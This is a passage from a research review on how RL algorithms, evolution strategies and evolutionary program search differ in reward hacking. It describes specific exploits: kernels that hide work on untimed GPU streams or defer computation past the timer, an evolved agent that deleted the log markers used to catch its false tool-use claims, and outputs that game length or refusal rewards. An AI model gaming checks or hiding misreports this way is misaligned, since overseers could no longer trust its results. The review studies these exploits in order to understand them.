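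Within a group, however, RLOO and GRPO push the model in the same direction, as *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows for rewards of 0 or 1. If ρ is the share of successful answers, RLOO scales the common direction by ρ(1 − ρ) and GRPO by the square root of that. Step size may therefore explain part of the difference in the multimodal study, although an optimiser that rescales gradients would cancel some of this effect.

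The KL penalty adds to the imbalance. Its coefficient was 0.04 for both methods, but GRPO divides the rewards by their group's standard deviation before weighing them against the penalty. In a group that mixes +5 and −1, the standard deviation is usually between 2 and 3, so the same coefficient restrains GRPO two to three times as strongly.

DAPO is a variant of GRPO that sets separate limits on how far an update may raise or lower an answer's probability. Yao and colleagues propose that only larger models can stay diverse under these limits. They did not test this by changing the limits alone, and they list only one limit, 0.2, in their DAPO settings.

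The comparison cannot show which algorithm is least prone to reward hacking, because the model could only raise its score by moving closer to the refusal phrase. The hacking rate therefore mostly measures how far each method got in two passes over 500 training examples. At 2 billion parameters, RLOO raised the reward fastest, followed by DAPO and then GRPO, and the hacking rates fit that order. RLOO's rate may have reached a ceiling. The judge does not count a correct refusal as hacking, so if about two thirds of the test questions were harmless, a model of any size that refused everything would have a hacking rate of about 67%.

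### How much the reward matters

The same study kept GRPO but varied the reward. An "outcome-only" reward was based on whether the model refused risky questions and answered harmless ones. An "answer-aware" reward also gave credit for using words from a reference answer.

| Model size (parameters) | Hacking, outcome-only | Hacking, answer-aware |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
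| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

The outcome-only reward was clearly flawed because it favored refusing every question over answering every question. Refusing earned +3 on risky questions and −1.5 on harmless ones, while answering earned −3 and +1.5. Since 234 of the 649 training questions were risky, a model that always refused would average about +0.12, and one that always answered would average about −0.12. A penalty of 0.01 per word further favored short refusals.

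The better reward cut hacking by about 17 percentage points at the two smallest model sizes, 5 points at 8 billion parameters and 6 points at 32 billion. The gaps between algorithms reached about 22 points, but those runs used the extreme reward and different training data. Yao and colleagues did not run RLOO or DAPO with the more ordinary rewards, so their results don't show which factor has the larger effect in normal training. However, no algorithm's hacking rate fell below 45.5% with the extreme reward, whereas GRPO's stayed at or below 25.5% with the answer-aware reward on clear-cut questions.

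In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the RL variant makes no difference to the final behaviour. Their model chooses between a hard strategy, which pursues a main reward such as correctness, and an easy strategy, which pursues a secondary reward such as brevity. In one simulation, the hard strategy earned an average of 0.91 of the main reward and 0.1 of the secondary one, for a total of 1.01. The easy strategy earned 0.1 and 1, for a total of 1.1. GRPO, two of its variants and exact policy gradient all ended with the easy strategy, although it made up only 5% of outputs at the start, compared with 45% for the hard strategy.

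Rewarding brevity only when the answer was also correct reversed the result. Qwen3-4B trained on the sum of the correctness and brevity rewards gave at least one correct answer in four attempts on 22.0% of problems, compared with 58.1% when trained on the conditional reward.

Older RL algorithms show a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, developed a method for detecting gaming and checked it on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes from 15 environments and five algorithms. An earlier version of the paper, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, reports that hacking was most frequent with A3C (26.4% of episodes) and least frequent with SAC (17.8%). Shihab and colleagues attribute the gap to A3C's aggressive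 exploration and SAC's more cautious updates.

The environments may explain some of that gap. SAC was designed for continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, while two of the other algorithms need a fixed list of actions. Hacking was rarer in the continuous robot simulations (16.2%) than in Atari games (28.7%), so an algorithm's average depends on which environments it ran in. In a separate experiment with 600 runs, hacking rates were 31.2 percentage points lower when the reward matched the true objective well than when it matched poorly. That difference is more than three times the gap between A3C and SAC.

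### Cautious training before RL

Training before RL may also change how much a model games its reward. Developers often begin with DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Its coefficient β sets how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. Too much of this training can also make answers worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' RL curve also described how answer quality changed with KL divergence under DPO and similar methods.

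In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that a more cautious first stage of training made later RL less safe. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of β, then continued with RL against three small reward models while checking accuracy on school mathematics problems. Their measure of accumulated hacking damage rose from 31.1 at the lowest β to 43.0 at the middle value and 145.8 at the highest. They argue that cautious training narrows the range of answers, so later RL quickly concentrates on the reward models' errors.

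The evidence for this explanation is poor. The diversity of the three models' outputs, measured by entropy, was almost identical before RL, and the paper's appendix proves that entropy should rise with β, not fall. β also set the strength of the KL penalty during RL, so the experiment changed both stages at once. The damage measure counts only moments when the proxy had improved more than accuracy, relative to their starting values, but for most of the training accuracy had improved more. Three results would also come out in increasing order by chance one time in six. The experiment gives a reason to test cautious first stages, but it does not establish that they are harmful.

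### Algorithm or amount of optimisation

The amount of optimisation explains more of the gaming in these experiments than the choice of algorithm. In Gao and colleagues' RL runs, the gold reward depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, however strong the KL penalty was. The penalty worked like stopping the run earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same.

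However, the score alone does not measure how hard a method has optimised. In the multiplication experiment, three learning rates brought the network to nearly the same test score when all the problems shared one accepted wrong answer. At the lowest rate, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose by 3 percentage points on average. At three times that rate, it rose by 60 points, and it rose in all ten runs. Changing the learning rate within one algorithm therefore made a larger difference than any gap between algorithms in the multimodal study.

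A fair test would train models with GRPO, RLOO and DAPO, each at several learning rates, on a reward that models can also earn without hacking, and compare the number of hacks at equal scores. If the gap between GRPO and RLOO comes mainly from step size, it should shrink when each method's learning rate and KL penalty suit the size of its advantages.

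## Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning on the same language model

GRPO, RLOO and DAPO all sample tokens, whereas evolution strategies (ES) perturb the model's parameters, so switching to ES changes the search process more than switching among those three methods. The most direct comparison of ES and reinforcement learning on a score with a known flaw is the conciseness experiment by Qiu and colleagues, first posted in September 2025. In their ICML 2026 abstract, they list lower susceptibility to reward hacking among the advantages of ES.

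### The conciseness experiment

Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with seven billion parameters, on only two prompts. One asked for the sum of 3 and 5. The other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. The shortest correct answers on file were "8" and "No". With s for that answer and y for the model's answer, the reward was

R = −|length(y) − length(s)|,

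counted in characters. To the penguin question, "Yes" would lose one point and "Up" would get full marks.

Each method produced 30 answers per prompt in each of 1,000 iterations, or 60,000 in all. GRPO sampled the 30 answers from one model, while ES made 30 noisy copies of the model and took one answer from each. Qiu and colleagues ran every setting four times with different random seeds. They then tested the models on eight new questions, such as what the capital of France is, and collected 20 answers to each.

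GRPO's strings of nonsense symbols appeared in some runs with a KL penalty coefficient β of 0 or 0.01. ES used no KL penalty and produced no such strings. The table gives means and standard deviations across runs, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in length and 0 is a difference of 2,000 characters.

| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Nonsense answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
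| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None |

Qiu and colleagues left the hacked runs out of these means, so the first two rows cover at most three runs each. ES therefore matched the reward of the GRPO runs that did not hack. The hacked runs' scores are missing, but they may have been higher than any ES run's, because nonsense of the right length earns a perfect score.

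The number of hacked GRPO runs is also missing, and it affects how strongly the lack of hacking in the ES runs suggests a real difference between the methods. If each GRPO run had a 25% chance of hacking, eight ES runs with the same chance would all stay clean 10% of the time. If the chance was 50%, all eight would stay clean only 0.4% of the time.

A slightly larger penalty (β = 0.0167) also stopped the hacking. GRPO then produced no nonsense, and its average reward was higher than with no penalty. Qiu and colleagues object that the best β probably differs from problem to problem and takes a long search to find. This is a fair argument that ES is more convenient, but a GRPO user could still have avoided this exploit by raising β, without changing the search process.

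The exploit is also unusually crude. It earns no more than a correct answer of the same length, so a search can reach the maximum score with correct answers. In most of the cases that worry developers, the exploit raises the score because honest success is hard. The trained models were not close to the maximum. A reward of 0.889 corresponds to an average error of 222 characters. Most ES answers scored near 1, so a minority of long answers probably caused most of this error, and the models could still have gained a lot by shortening them.

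### Noise in the tokens or in the parameters

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. One is that GRPO draws new random numbers at every token, which gives it many chances to sample a bad token, while each noisy copy of the model in ES uses a single draw for the whole answer. A nonsense string fits this explanation well, because one odd symbol followed by a stop token can earn nearly the full reward.

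However, the ES runs also used greedy decoding, so each copy always chose its most probable token. Suppose an honest first token has a probability of 50% and a certain nonsense symbol has 0.1%. GRPO will sample the symbol about once in a thousand answers. Under greedy decoding, the symbol appears only if the noise closes the gap between the two tokens' logits, which is ln 500, or about 6.2. If the noise changes that gap by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1, this happens about three times in ten billion. With a standard deviation of 2, it happens about as often as under sampling. Greedy decoding may therefore have kept the exploit from appearing in the ES runs, depending on how much noise of size σ changes the logits. An ES run whose copies sampled their tokens would show how much of the difference between ES and GRPO comes from the decoding.

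The explanation also applies only to exploits that need one or two unlikely tokens. If an exploit requires many coordinated choices, parameter noise can make it easier to find. The ES agents in Q*bert found theirs with almost no source of variation besides parameter noise.

### Whether hacked solutions are fragile

The other explanation is that ES avoids narrow exploits by averaging the score over noisy models. Qiu and colleagues argue that a hacked solution usually has few good solutions near it. They cite Lehman and colleagues' work as earlier evidence that ES is harder to hack, although the walking-robot experiment did not count exploits.

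There is little reason to expect solutions that hack the conciseness reward to be fragile, because the reward depends only on length. If noise turns "Paris" into "Porto", or five symbols into five other symbols, the reward stays the same. Smoothing therefore favours models that reliably stop early, whether or not their output makes sense.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies* raised a more general form of this objection. The commenter argued that "reward hacking" is a human category that neither the model nor the reward function distinguishes, so it would be surprising if all hacks shared a property as simple as sensitivity to parameter noise. Another commenter expected no qualitative difference, since ES and policy gradients estimate the gradient of the same average reward. That holds only for small σ, as was acknowledged later in the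 discussion. The post covers the September 2025 version and mentions a couple of hacked answers under ES, whereas the 2026 version reports none.

One commenter proposed measuring the reward around hacked solutions at different noise levels, which requires no training. An experimenter could add noise with σ = 0.001 to the hacked GRPO models and to the honest ones, a thousand times each, and compare how much reward they lose. If the hacked models lost no more than the honest ones, smoothing would not explain why ES avoided the exploit. Qiu and colleagues write that they do not yet have direct evidence for their broader hypothesis that ES smooths a jagged reward landscape.

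### Low divergence and honest answers

Qiu and colleagues use KL divergence to judge whether a model has kept its original behaviour, and report that it correlates strongly with question-answering performance. In their results, however, KL divergence doesn't separate the settings that hacked from those that didn't. The two GRPO settings that never hacked moved further from the original model, on average, than the surviving GRPO runs with no penalty. ES with σ = 0.0015 had almost the same divergence as those surviving runs.

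A model can also learn to cheat every time while its KL divergence from the original model stays low. Suppose that a model cheats on a coding test in 1% of its answers, and training makes it cheat every time without changing how it writes the cheating programs. Each cheating answer is now 100 times as probable as before, so the KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats. For a program of 500 tokens, that is about 0.009 nats per token. An exploit requires less divergence if the original model was more likely to produce it.

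The main results give reward and divergence but not accuracy on the eight test questions. A count of correct answers would have been more informative, because a short wrong answer in ordinary words would not show up as hacking in either measure.

### A random walk through parameter space

A model can also diverge little on the training task but change a lot elsewhere. Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks in succession: arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and yes-or-no reading questions. They used GRPO without a KL penalty. ES moved the parameters 87 to 107 times as far from the original model as GRPO did. It changed nearly all of them, while GRPO hardly moved about 88% of them.

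Hoy and colleagues explain the distance as a random walk. Most directions in parameter space have almost no effect on the score. In such a direction, the standardised score Zᵢ of each noisy copy is unrelated to its noise εᵢ, but the update still adds

(α/N)(Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_Nε_N),

where N is the number of copies and α the learning rate. Standardising makes the squares of the Zᵢ add up to N, so for any single parameter the sum in brackets has variance N and the whole update has variance α²/N. Over T iterations the variances add up to α²T/N. With d parameters, the expected squared distance from the start is therefore

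α²dT/N.

In this experiment α was 0.00075, N was 30 and each task took 100 iterations. Taking d as four billion gives the predictions below.

| Tasks completed | ES distance, predicted | ES distance, measured | GRPO distance, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

The formula uses no information about the tasks or the rewards, yet it predicts the distance to within 1%. Qiu and colleagues had already noticed that their parameter changes on a similar arithmetic task looked much like a random walk, although the changes in the conciseness experiment deviated from one.

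ES can learn despite this because its useful steps add up while the random ones largely cancel. If the slope of the landscape explains a share s of the variation in reward, the average step along the gradient is α√s. These steps all point in the same direction, so T iterations cover αT√s. The random movement in any single direction typically reaches only α√(T/N). For s = 0.1, T = 100 and N = 30, the useful movement is about 17 times the random movement in one direction. But there are billions of directions, so random movement makes up almost all of the total distance.

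This also means that a large distance is not evidence of gaming. An exploit that raises the score belongs to the useful part of the movement, which ES and GRPO share. The rest is a random walk, which does not favour exploits but changes behaviours that the score doesn't measure, in no particular direction. If the score doesn't measure honesty or refusals, training could change those behaviours by accident, and more so the longer ES runs.

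### Drift on other tasks

Hoy and colleagues measured such side effects by comparing how much each training stage changed the model's outputs on the task being trained and on the other three. The average off-task KL divergence was 0.533 times the on-task divergence for ES and 0.228 times for GRPO. For example, training on mathematics shifted the outputs on chemistry by an average of 0.62 nats under ES and 0.01 under GRPO.

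These averages come from three seeds, and results varied widely between them. The standard deviation of the ratio was 0.407 for ES and 0.108 for GRPO, so the difference between the means is only about 1.3 times its standard error. Training on chemistry with GRPO usually moved the model's outputs on the reading questions by less than 0.1 nats, but in one run it moved them by 4.4 nats.

On two tests that were not part of the training, each method raised one score and lowered the other. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under ES and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. The score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, rose from 79.7% to 81.9% under ES and fell to 78.4% under GRPO.

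Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found a larger loss. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 200 arithmetic puzzles and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Under ES, performance on the puzzles had nearly levelled off after about 200 iterations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. Abdi and colleagues attribute the loss to the size and density of the ES updates, but they acknowledge that one held-out test can't capture everything a model might lose.

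Their results also raise a question about the original comparison. On the same type of puzzle and with the same model, Qiu and colleagues report 37.3% accuracy for ES and at most 27.8% for GRPO, while Abdi and colleagues report 53.0% for ES and 56.4% for GRPO. The two groups evaluated their models differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the ranking reversed. GRPO's accuracy evidently depends a good deal on how carefully researchers set it up, and how much it hacks could too.

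### Whether the drift causes the forgetting

In May 2026, Qiu's group at the Cognizant AI Lab addressed the forgetting result in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (Schweighofer, Hayes et al., 2026). The lab's summary, *Preventing Forgetting in LLM Training with Evolution Strategies*, describes the effect as performance drift, because accuracy on earlier tasks often recovers as ES training continues. It adds that RL can cause the same drift.

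*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) disputes that moving far in parameter space causes forgetting. They trained four models with ES and with GRPO, using the same amount of computation. ES moved the parameters 41 to 44 times as far. When they reset all the smaller ES changes, which were 78% to 93% of the total, accuracy on the training task stayed about the same. This agrees with the random-walk account, in which most of the movement does not improve the score.

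Ba and colleagues conclude that ES generally preserves other skills, and suggest that Abdi and colleagues saw a model overfit a small training set. They trained three of their models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The following changes, in percentage points, come from their published scores. The last two columns are averages over five other tasks. The first of these counts a question as solved if the model gets it right in one attempt, and the second if it gets it right in at least one of 32 attempts.

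| Model and method | GSM8K, one attempt | Other tasks, one attempt | Other tasks, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | +7.8 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ES | +2.9 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO | +7.0 | +2.3 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ES | +3.9 | +1.5 | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | +0.5 | +0.9 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ES | −0.8 | −0.5 | +0.2 |

ES does better on the other tasks only when the model gets 32 attempts. With one attempt, GRPO improved all three models more. ES also learned less of the task it was trained on, so it had less occasion to forget. Comparing the methods at equal computation is sensible for judging efficiency, but a comparison of side effects needs equal scores.

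Still, the study shows that a model can move a long way without a general collapse, which a simple link between distance and forgetting would not predict. It gives weaker evidence that forgetting comes from overfitting to a small training set. One of Ba and colleagues' models was the one that Abdi and colleagues had used, but the training task, the size of the training set and the held-out tests all differed, so something other than the larger training set could explain why it forgot less. Hoy and colleagues have some evidence that drift causes forgetting. When they moved the original model in random directions, its accuracy on held-out tests declined much as it did along the ES direction. Overfitting cannot explain that decline, because random directions are not fitted to any data. Most likely, models tolerate drift up to some distance and lose skills beyond it, and the limit depends on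 the model and the skill.

### The range of answers

The gains at 32 attempts reflect GRPO's tendency to concentrate a model's answers on a few possibilities, while ES keeps more of the original variety. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026), also from Qiu's group, reports the same pattern for models of up to 32 billion parameters. On three mathematics benchmarks, the ES model failed on 24 questions that the original model had answered correctly, compared with 106 for a model trained with RL. In more than a quarter of those 106 cases, the RL model gave nearly the same wrong answer every time. Another team had trained and released the RL model, so the two models differ in more than the search process.

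Some of the variety is less useful than it seems, because a model can score higher at 32 attempts on a multiple-choice benchmark just by varying its guesses more. GPQA, one of Ba and colleagues' benchmarks, offers four options per question, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time on a single attempt and at least once in 32 attempts 99.99% of the time.

If a model trained with ES learns an exploit, the variety in its answers may keep honest ones common enough for a user to notice the inconsistency or get an honest one by sampling again. But a search that preserves unlikely answers also preserves unlikely exploits, which a later round of RL could amplify. None of these studies of coverage and forgetting counted exploits.

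### Coding tasks with a known loophole

The obvious next experiment is to run ES on a coding environment with a loophole that RL-trained models are known to exploit. The LessWrong post suggested this in 2025, using OpenAI's reward-hacking environment, but as of December 2026 no one appears to have published such a test.

Environments suitable for comparing ES and RL already exist. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, a model has write access to the function that tests its code, and under RL it learns to replace the checks with print statements that always pass. ES needs only a score from the environment, so it could run there unchanged, and *DART-ES* (2026) has already applied a version of ES to ordinary code generation. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) comes closest in design to this comparison. It runs GRPO and an evolutionary search on the same exploitable reward, but the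 search rewrites strategies in text and does not change the model's parameters.

Such a test would also help separate the two explanations for the conciseness result. Rewriting a test function takes dozens of coherent tokens, so one stray token is not enough to discover it, and ES should lose any advantage it gets from avoiding token noise. If ES still cheated less at the same score, the fragility of hacked solutions would become a more plausible explanation. The starting model should already cheat occasionally, at a known rate, since otherwise an absence of cheating might only mean that ES never found the exploit. The ES copies should sample their tokens in at least some runs, because a model that cheats in 1% of its samples may never do so under greedy decoding.

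## Evolutionary search over programs and prompts

Evolutionary search can also vary a program or a prompt instead of a model's parameters. In each round, a mutation operator changes earlier candidates, a test harness runs and scores the results, and the best become starting points for the next round. Any exploit the search finds is usually in code or text that people can read.

### The sorting program that returned nothing

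In a classic case of test-gaming, researchers gave a buggy sorting program to GenProg, a genetic-programming system that repairs software by deleting, copying and moving pieces of its code. The tests checked that the output was in order, but not that it contained all the input numbers. GenProg's repair made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order.

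Random edits easily find exploits that score well by producing no output, because many ways of breaking a program leave it with no output. A longer exploit, such as finding the file of expected answers and printing its contents, would take many correct edits, and most of the intermediate programs would score nothing.

Using a language model as the mutation operator makes longer exploits easier to find, because the model can write a whole working function in one step. The model usually also receives some of the best earlier candidates and their scores. An exploit that scores well becomes an example for the model to build on, so it can spread from prompt to prompt without any change to the model.

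### Loopholes in mathematical searches

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a search of this kind. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems, most of which involve finding an object that makes some quantity as large or small as possible. In its standard mode, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that are themselves search procedures. Each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and its score is the quality of what it finds.

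Georgiev and colleagues observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the evaluation. Some problems require a condition to hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative, but the evaluator checked it only at discrete points. For example, if it checks at every multiple of 1/1000, cos(2000πx) looks like a positive constant because it equals 1 at all of these points, but it falls to −1 halfway between them and averages zero. Other loopholes came from unreliable answers by cheap language models.

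The paper doesn't give a count of these cases. In mathematics, though, researchers can often check a final object more strictly than would be practical for thousands of candidates. For one construction, Georgiev and colleagues had other AI systems write a proof and then verify it formally. No comparable check exists for whether a coding agent is generally competent or honest.

### An agent that edited its own markers

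In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved coding agents. Each agent is a language model with fixed parameters plus the code that gives it tools and instructions. In each iteration, an agent from an archive examines logs of its test results and rewrites its own code. If the new version still works, it joins the archive. Agents with higher scores and fewer descendants are more likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance. After 80 iterations, the success rate on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

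Zhang and colleagues also used the system to reduce how often its agents falsely claimed to have run a tool. The functions that checked for these claims relied on special markers in the agents' logs. One agent removed the markers, despite being told not to, so the functions could no longer detect false claims and gave it a perfect score. Such hacking was more common when the checking functions were not hidden from the agents.

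That last result points to a difference between language models and random mutation. A language model that can read the test may infer how to pass it, so an exploit can appear on the first attempt even if random edits would be very unlikely to produce it. RL creates the same opportunity when the agent has access to its test code. The opportunity depends on whether the proposer can see the test, which can vary within both evolutionary search and RL.

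### GPU kernels under evolution

A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), often written in Nvidia's CUDA language. KernelBench is a benchmark of 250 tasks based on programs in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. Each task is to write kernels that perform the same calculation as a given program, but faster. The test harness compares the two versions' outputs on random inputs and measures their running times. Some teams have optimised for this benchmark with evolutionary search and others with RL, and their results are the nearest thing to a natural experiment on the two methods.

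*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes an evolutionary system built at the company Sakana AI. Its language models generate kernels in batches of four, given up to five correct earlier kernels ordered from slowest to fastest. The system produced 30,615 kernels, or about 122 per task. After the release, a Twitter user tested some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check.

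It is unclear how often this happened. The revised report says "a small percentage of cases", while the company's statement at the time, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), says "a number of cases". Lange and colleagues had reported 63 successes on the 100 simplest tasks, with a median speed of 1.13 times PyTorch's. *EvoEngineer* (2025) re-evaluated the released kernels and found 22 successes and a median of 0.82 times. It notes that the two sets of results are not comparable, because the original figures came from scripts that were not public.

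*EvoEngineer* also repeated the search with the exploit fixed and reached a median of 1.10, so the system could find real improvements. The released kernels were plausibly poor because exploits ranked highest, so the search selected and built on them instead of on legitimate kernels that were slightly slower.

### When a faster program counts as an exploit

Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a later version of the search on 200 KernelBench tasks. Its kernels averaged 3.13 times PyTorch's speed, well above the published result of Kevin, an RL-trained model. After the researchers excluded tasks they considered compromised, the average fell to 1.49 times PyTorch's speed.

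This drop does not measure cheating directly. Of the 88 tasks on the list, 62 are there only because a language model judged that the PyTorch program was inefficient or did redundant work. One of these programs multiplies an N × N diagonal matrix by an N × M matrix. It first builds the full diagonal matrix, including the zeros off the diagonal, so it needs about N²M multiplications. Scaling each row of the second matrix directly takes NM and gives the same answer for every input.

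The evolutionary search found this shortcut, and the resulting kernel ran 51 times as fast as PyTorch. Lange and colleagues present this kernel as an example of an exploit. An RL-trained system found the same shortcut, with a 64-fold speed-up, and its developers present it as a success. Whether the shortcut is an exploit depends on the intended objective. It solves the stated problem, but it is weak evidence of skill at writing low-level GPU code, which the benchmark was meant to measure.

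In another example, one step of the task applies softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into proportions, to lists of length one. That step always gives 1, regardless of the earlier steps, and the remaining steps only turn the 1 into another constant. The evolved kernel writes that constant and runs 124 times as fast as PyTorch. Its source code still contains loops for the compute-intensive earlier steps but never uses their result, so someone who skims the code might think the kernel performs the full computation.

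### GPU kernels under reinforcement learning

The 64-fold speed-up came from CUDA-L1, a system trained with GRPO using the speed of its kernels as the reward (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *CUDA-L1*). In the first version, 82 of 250 kernels (32.8%) exploited the timer. A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, and the harness timed only the main one. These kernels moved their work to other streams, so the clock stopped before the work was done. The average speed-up appeared to be 18-fold, compared with 3.12-fold in the final system. If the other 168 kernels averaged 3.12-fold, the 82 must have averaged about 48-fold.

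CUDA-L1 found other exploits. Some kernels returned an object that did its calculation only when the correctness check read it, after timing had ended. GitHub users discovered this exploit. Other kernels reduced the size of the task, for example by shrinking the batch. Some stored a result under the memory address of its input and returned it again when a new input had the same address. Reusing results this way should give wrong answers, but on a few tasks the old and new outputs were close enough to pass the check, which allowed small errors.

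In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) also used GRPO to train a language model to write kernels. In early experiments with a smaller model, it often copied the PyTorch program, inherited its code or called it as a fallback when its own kernel failed. A stronger starting model did this less, but on tasks with several steps it sometimes rewrote only the steps that needed little compute and left the most compute-heavy one in PyTorch.

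The scoring rule favored copying PyTorch over writing a slower kernel. A correct kernel scored 0.3 plus its speed relative to PyTorch, and an incorrect one scored 0. A copy runs at PyTorch's speed, so it scored 1.3, while a genuine kernel running at 0.6 times that speed would score 0.9. Baronio and colleagues add that when a model can't write correct kernels, a hack may be the only answer that gets any reward, and GRPO reinforces a lone rewarded answer most strongly. They responded by giving a score of 0 to any kernel that contained PyTorch's own operations.

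### Whether the exploits differ

| Exploit | System | What it gets around |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a memory flaw to avoid checking | AI CUDA Engineer (evolution) | Correctness check |
| Runs work on an untimed stream | CUDA-L1 (RL) | Timer |
| Delays calculation until timing ends | CUDA-L1 (RL) | Timer |
| Shrinks the task | CUDA-L1 (RL) | Size of the calculation |
| Returns stored results | CUDA-L1 (RL) | Correctness check |
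| Copies, inherits or falls back on PyTorch | Kevin (RL) | Requirement to write a kernel |
| Rewrites only the cheap steps | Kevin (RL) | Requirement to write a useful kernel |

The RL teams list more kinds of exploit, but this may only reflect how closely they looked and what they chose to report. Some loopholes were available to both searches. Baronio and colleagues fixed a bug in KernelBench's harness that let a kernel reuse the memory where the PyTorch program had just written the correct answer, so a kernel that calculated only part of the output could pass. Sakana's memory exploit may have used the same bug or a similar one, but the report does not give enough detail to tell. The diagonal-matrix shortcut certainly appeared in both. These overlaps suggest the harness and the tasks largely determine which exploits a search finds.

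Which search process games tests more cannot be determined from the reported numbers. CUDA-L1's 32.8% is the share of kernels in an early version that used one timer exploit. Sakana's "small percentage" refers to a different exploit, and Sakana does not say what it is a percentage of. Baronio and colleagues give no rate.

Exploits were hard to detect under both searches, even though every kernel was readable source code. Outsiders found the memory exploit in the evolved kernels and the delayed calculation in CUDA-L1's kernels. Once people know what to look for, a released archive is easy to clean. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) filtered Sakana's kernels before using them as a baseline. For each of 59 problems, it took the fastest kernel marked correct, and moved to the next fastest if a review judged it to be gaming or only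 calling PyTorch. This filtering works equally well on kernels from an RL-trained model, but it doesn't remove the model's tendency to write more exploits.

### What else differed between the kernel projects

The teams used different models and harnesses. For example, CUDA-L1 checked each kernel on 1,000 random inputs because Li and colleagues found that the five used in earlier work were too few. Each team also closed loopholes as it found them, so its later results came from a different test than its earlier ones. *CUDA Agent* (2026), a later RL project, cites the hacking in Sakana's work when describing its own precautions.

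Evolution and RL also overlap in practice. The AI CUDA Engineer's proposers included o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, reasoning models already trained with RL, and they may have tended to exploit tests before the evolutionary search began. CUDA-L1 keeps a database of its earlier kernels and puts two of them, with their scores, into each prompt, so it combines an evolutionary search over programs with RL on the model that proposes them.

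Li and colleagues came close to running a controlled comparison, because they also tested a purely evolutionary baseline on the same 250 tasks, using four language models with fixed parameters. Its average speed-ups ranged from 1.18 to 1.41, compared with 2.41 for ordinary GRPO and 3.12 for the full system. But they don't report a hacking rate for the baseline. A useful follow-up would be to run both searches from the same model on the original, flawed harness and count stream exploits at equal measured speed-ups.

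Models can game tests frequently even when their parameters aren't being trained. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studied agents that repeatedly improved code using feedback from a public set of tests, while the researchers kept a more realistic set hidden. On KernelBench, 73.8% of the optimisations improved the public score but not the hidden one, compared with 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems. The hacking rate rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

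This broad definition of hacking also covers code that merely overfits the public tests. Lange and colleagues saw such overfitting in their own search, where some kernels lost their speed advantage on input sizes the search had not used. Still, the gap grew with the number of steps, as it does under RL, even though only the code was changing. Asking the agents to criticise their own work lowered hacking on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but had no consistent benefit on ALE-Bench and sometimes made hacking worse.

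### Evolving a prompt
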